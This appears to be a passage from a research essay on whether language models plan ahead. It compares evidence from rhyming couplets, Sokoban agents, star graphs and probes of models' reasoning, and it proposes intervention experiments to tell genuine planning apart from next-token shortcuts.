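Most of the evidence from language models concerns whether they represent alternatives. Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" active at the same time, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that models' activations retain information about correct continuations that the models didn't write. The paper's result is a statistical association averaged over many texts, so it doesn't show that the models compare the options.

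An experimenter could adapt Cruz's test to verse by making one ending harder to reach. For the carrot couplet, they could ask for a second line without a comparison, which rules out "like a starving rabbit" but not "a powerful habit". If the model's choice of ending depends on how a line could reach each word, "rabbit" should become weaker relative to "habit" at the line break. An equally long instruction that favours neither word would serve as a control.

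### Does the plan change when circumstances change?

Bush and colleagues changed some levels after the agent had begun. In all five published examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the arrows moved to another route. When the researchers instead removed a wall to open a better route, the arrows changed in only three of five examples. The researchers suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. Experimenters can detect this failure because they know the better route.

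Among the couplet results, Haiku's switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is closest to the added wall, but there the experimenters removed the plan itself. A closer test would leave the activations alone and replace the model's "like" with "a", so that the second line begins "His hunger was a" and "habit" becomes the easier ending. A model that revises its plan should then represent "habit" more strongly over the next few words and choose words that fit that ending. Checking only the last word wouldn't be enough, because a model that improvises could also end with "habit".

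The Sokoban evidence about how plans are revised can't be carried over directly to language models. The Sokoban network revises a route by overwriting the activations at the same squares, but a language model can't change what it stored at the line break. Any revised plan has to appear at a later token and outweigh the old one, which the model can still read. Researchers would have to search every later position for the revised plan, and they could easily miss it.

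### Could a shortcut give the same output?

Star graphs exclude shortcuts by making every branch look alike. Sokoban and chess exclude them less fully, so the evidence there has to come from interventions and comparisons with weaker or random networks. Verse is even less controlled, because the word "carrot" makes "rabbit" more likely even if the model doesn't use the rhyme.

Written reasoning has a similar problem. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict upcoming tokens in models' reasoning. The probes' top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but not for later ones. Probes could predict further ahead in tasks whose steps follow a regular pattern, but such steps are predictable even if the model has no plan.

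The symmetry of the star graph can't be reproduced in poetry, because an experimenter can't make all the possible endings of a poem equally likely. But a writing task can fix the relation between an early word and a late one. For example, an experimenter could ask for a rhyming second line whose first and last words start with the same letter. A model that has already chosen to end the line with "rabbit" should begin it with an R, or with an H if it has chosen "habit".

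The experimenter could then suppress "rabbit" and inject "habit" at the line break. If the model is planning, the opening letter should change to match the new ending, whereas next-token capture would put "habit" itself at the start. The feature for "habit" might also make other words beginning with H more likely, so the experimenter should repeat the injection without the letter rule. If the line then opens with an H just as often, the first word isn't evidence of a plan.
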